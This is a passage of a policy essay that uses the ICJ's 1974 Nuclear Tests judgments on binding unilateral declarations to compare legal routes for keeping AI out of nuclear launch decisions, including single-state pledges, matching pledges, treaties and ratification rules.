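A government can also bind itself legally without a treaty or a partner. The International Court of Justice held this in two parallel judgments on the same day in 1974, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* and *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)*.

France refused to sign the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Over a hundred states joined the treaty, and some lawyers argued that its rules had become binding on every state. France rejected that argument, as the legal scholar McWhinney notes, and kept testing in the Pacific. In May 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to order France to stop. France replied that the Court had no jurisdiction and never appeared before it. The judges issued an interim order in June, and France began another series of tests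 the following month.

In 1974 French leaders started to say that France would soon be ready to test underground instead of in the atmosphere. In June France told New Zealand in a note that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the French president said, without that qualification, that they would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone pointed out that he had not added the qualification, he agreed.

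The Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had legal force. It reasoned that a state that speaks publicly and means to bind itself has a legal duty to do what it said. Other states don't have to accept the promise or offer anything in return, and the promise can be spoken or written. The judges based this on good faith, the same principle that makes treaties binding, because other governments may rely on what they have heard. They added that France could not change its mind whenever it liked.

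The judges also said that when a state restricts its own freedom, a court should interpret its words narrowly. This mattered in 1995, when France resumed underground testing and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests.

The weakest part of the reasoning is the judges' finding that France meant to bind itself. No French leader had mentioned a legal duty. Australia's attorney-general said in September 1974 that the latest French statement fell "far short of an undertaking". *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, points out that the Court avoided deciding whether the tests were illegal, and that the nuclear powers might have ignored a ruling against them. The judges may therefore have stretched France's words to avoid ruling on the tests. In 1986 the Court was stricter and declined to treat a remark by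 Mali's president to a news agency as a binding promise.

Most existing statements on AI and nuclear launch would probably fail this test. The United States made its promise in a policy review that every new administration expects to rewrite. Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control but did not commit to maintaining it. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a television interview, and he was reporting what other people had agreed.

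A government could bind itself with a one-paragraph statement. For example, a British prime minister could tell the UN General Assembly that Britain accepts a legal duty, owed to all states, never to let a machine order the launch of a British nuclear weapon. The statement would need to define what counts as an order and specify whether Britain could withdraw after giving notice. A later prime minister could not then drop the promise as freely as they could an ordinary policy.

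That duty would be hard to enforce. Britain is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that generally accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent and take part. Britain could make its declaration more credible by lifting that exclusion for this one promise. Other governments would still struggle to prove a breach, whereas Australia and New Zealand could measure the fallout from a French test.

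### Choosing a route for nine states

The precedents differ greatly in speed. The table gives the time from the first public step to the result.

| Route | Example | Time | What changed | Main difference from AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge by one state | French statements on testing, 1974 | 4 months | France stopped testing in the atmosphere | Other countries could detect a test |
| Matching pledges | US and Soviet withdrawals, 1991 | 8 days to the first reply | Perhaps 17,000 weapons left service | Both sides were removing physical objects |
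| Treaty without the nuclear powers | TPNW | 2½ years | No known change in any nuclear arsenal | A launch-only rule would demand much less |
| Treaty with some nuclear powers | Biological weapons treaty | Under 3 years | The US programme ended and the Soviet one grew in secret | The US military saw little use for the weapons |
| Treaty with some nuclear powers | NPT | 10 years | Most countries never sought nuclear weapons | It mainly restricted countries without the weapons |

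A ban on AI in NC3 would restrict only nine states in practice, which is the biggest difference from nearly all the other cases. Ireland, Mexico and Canada could each recruit states whose membership achieved something by itself. If a hundred countries without nuclear weapons banned AI from nuclear command, no launch system would change, and they could only put pressure on the nine. A large majority at the UN is therefore a poor measure of progress, though it may influence governments that care about their reputation.

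Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, so an agreement between just two governments could cover most of the danger. Greene points out that Washington and Moscow reached major nuclear agreements during the Cold War despite deep distrust, citing the 1963 test ban and the NPT. Neither is an exact precedent for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions. Foreign instruments could detect the atmospheric tests banned in 1963, and the NPT barred the two governments from helping other countries get the bomb, which neither wanted to do anyway.

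An agreement between two states can also make them worry about a third. DiNanno (2026), a senior State Department official, told the Senate that New START had enabled China's nuclear expansion by limiting only American and Russian forces. That explanation is debatable, since China has its own reasons to want more weapons, but an administration that accepts it will be reluctant to agree to limits that leave China out. The worry makes less sense for launch decisions, because China has already affirmed human control over them.

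States can also withdraw from treaties. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002 and one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Leaving takes time, though. Under the biological weapons treaty, a state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons.

The routes can follow one another. With biological weapons, Britain offered a draft treaty, the United States gave up its weapons unilaterally, and the Soviet Union then agreed to a treaty. A similar sequence for nuclear launch might start with a binding British declaration, which France could easily match. Getting the United States, Russia or China to join would be harder, but Britain and France together have only about 4% of the world's nuclear weapons, so their promises alone would make little difference to the overall risk.

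The treaty's drafters would also have to decide which countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The biological weapons treaty required 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force because all 44 countries on a list must ratify it, and several have not. If a treaty on nuclear launch required all nine nuclear-armed states to ratify it, North Korea alone could block it. A treaty that required only the United States, Russia and China would cover more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and let the other six join later.
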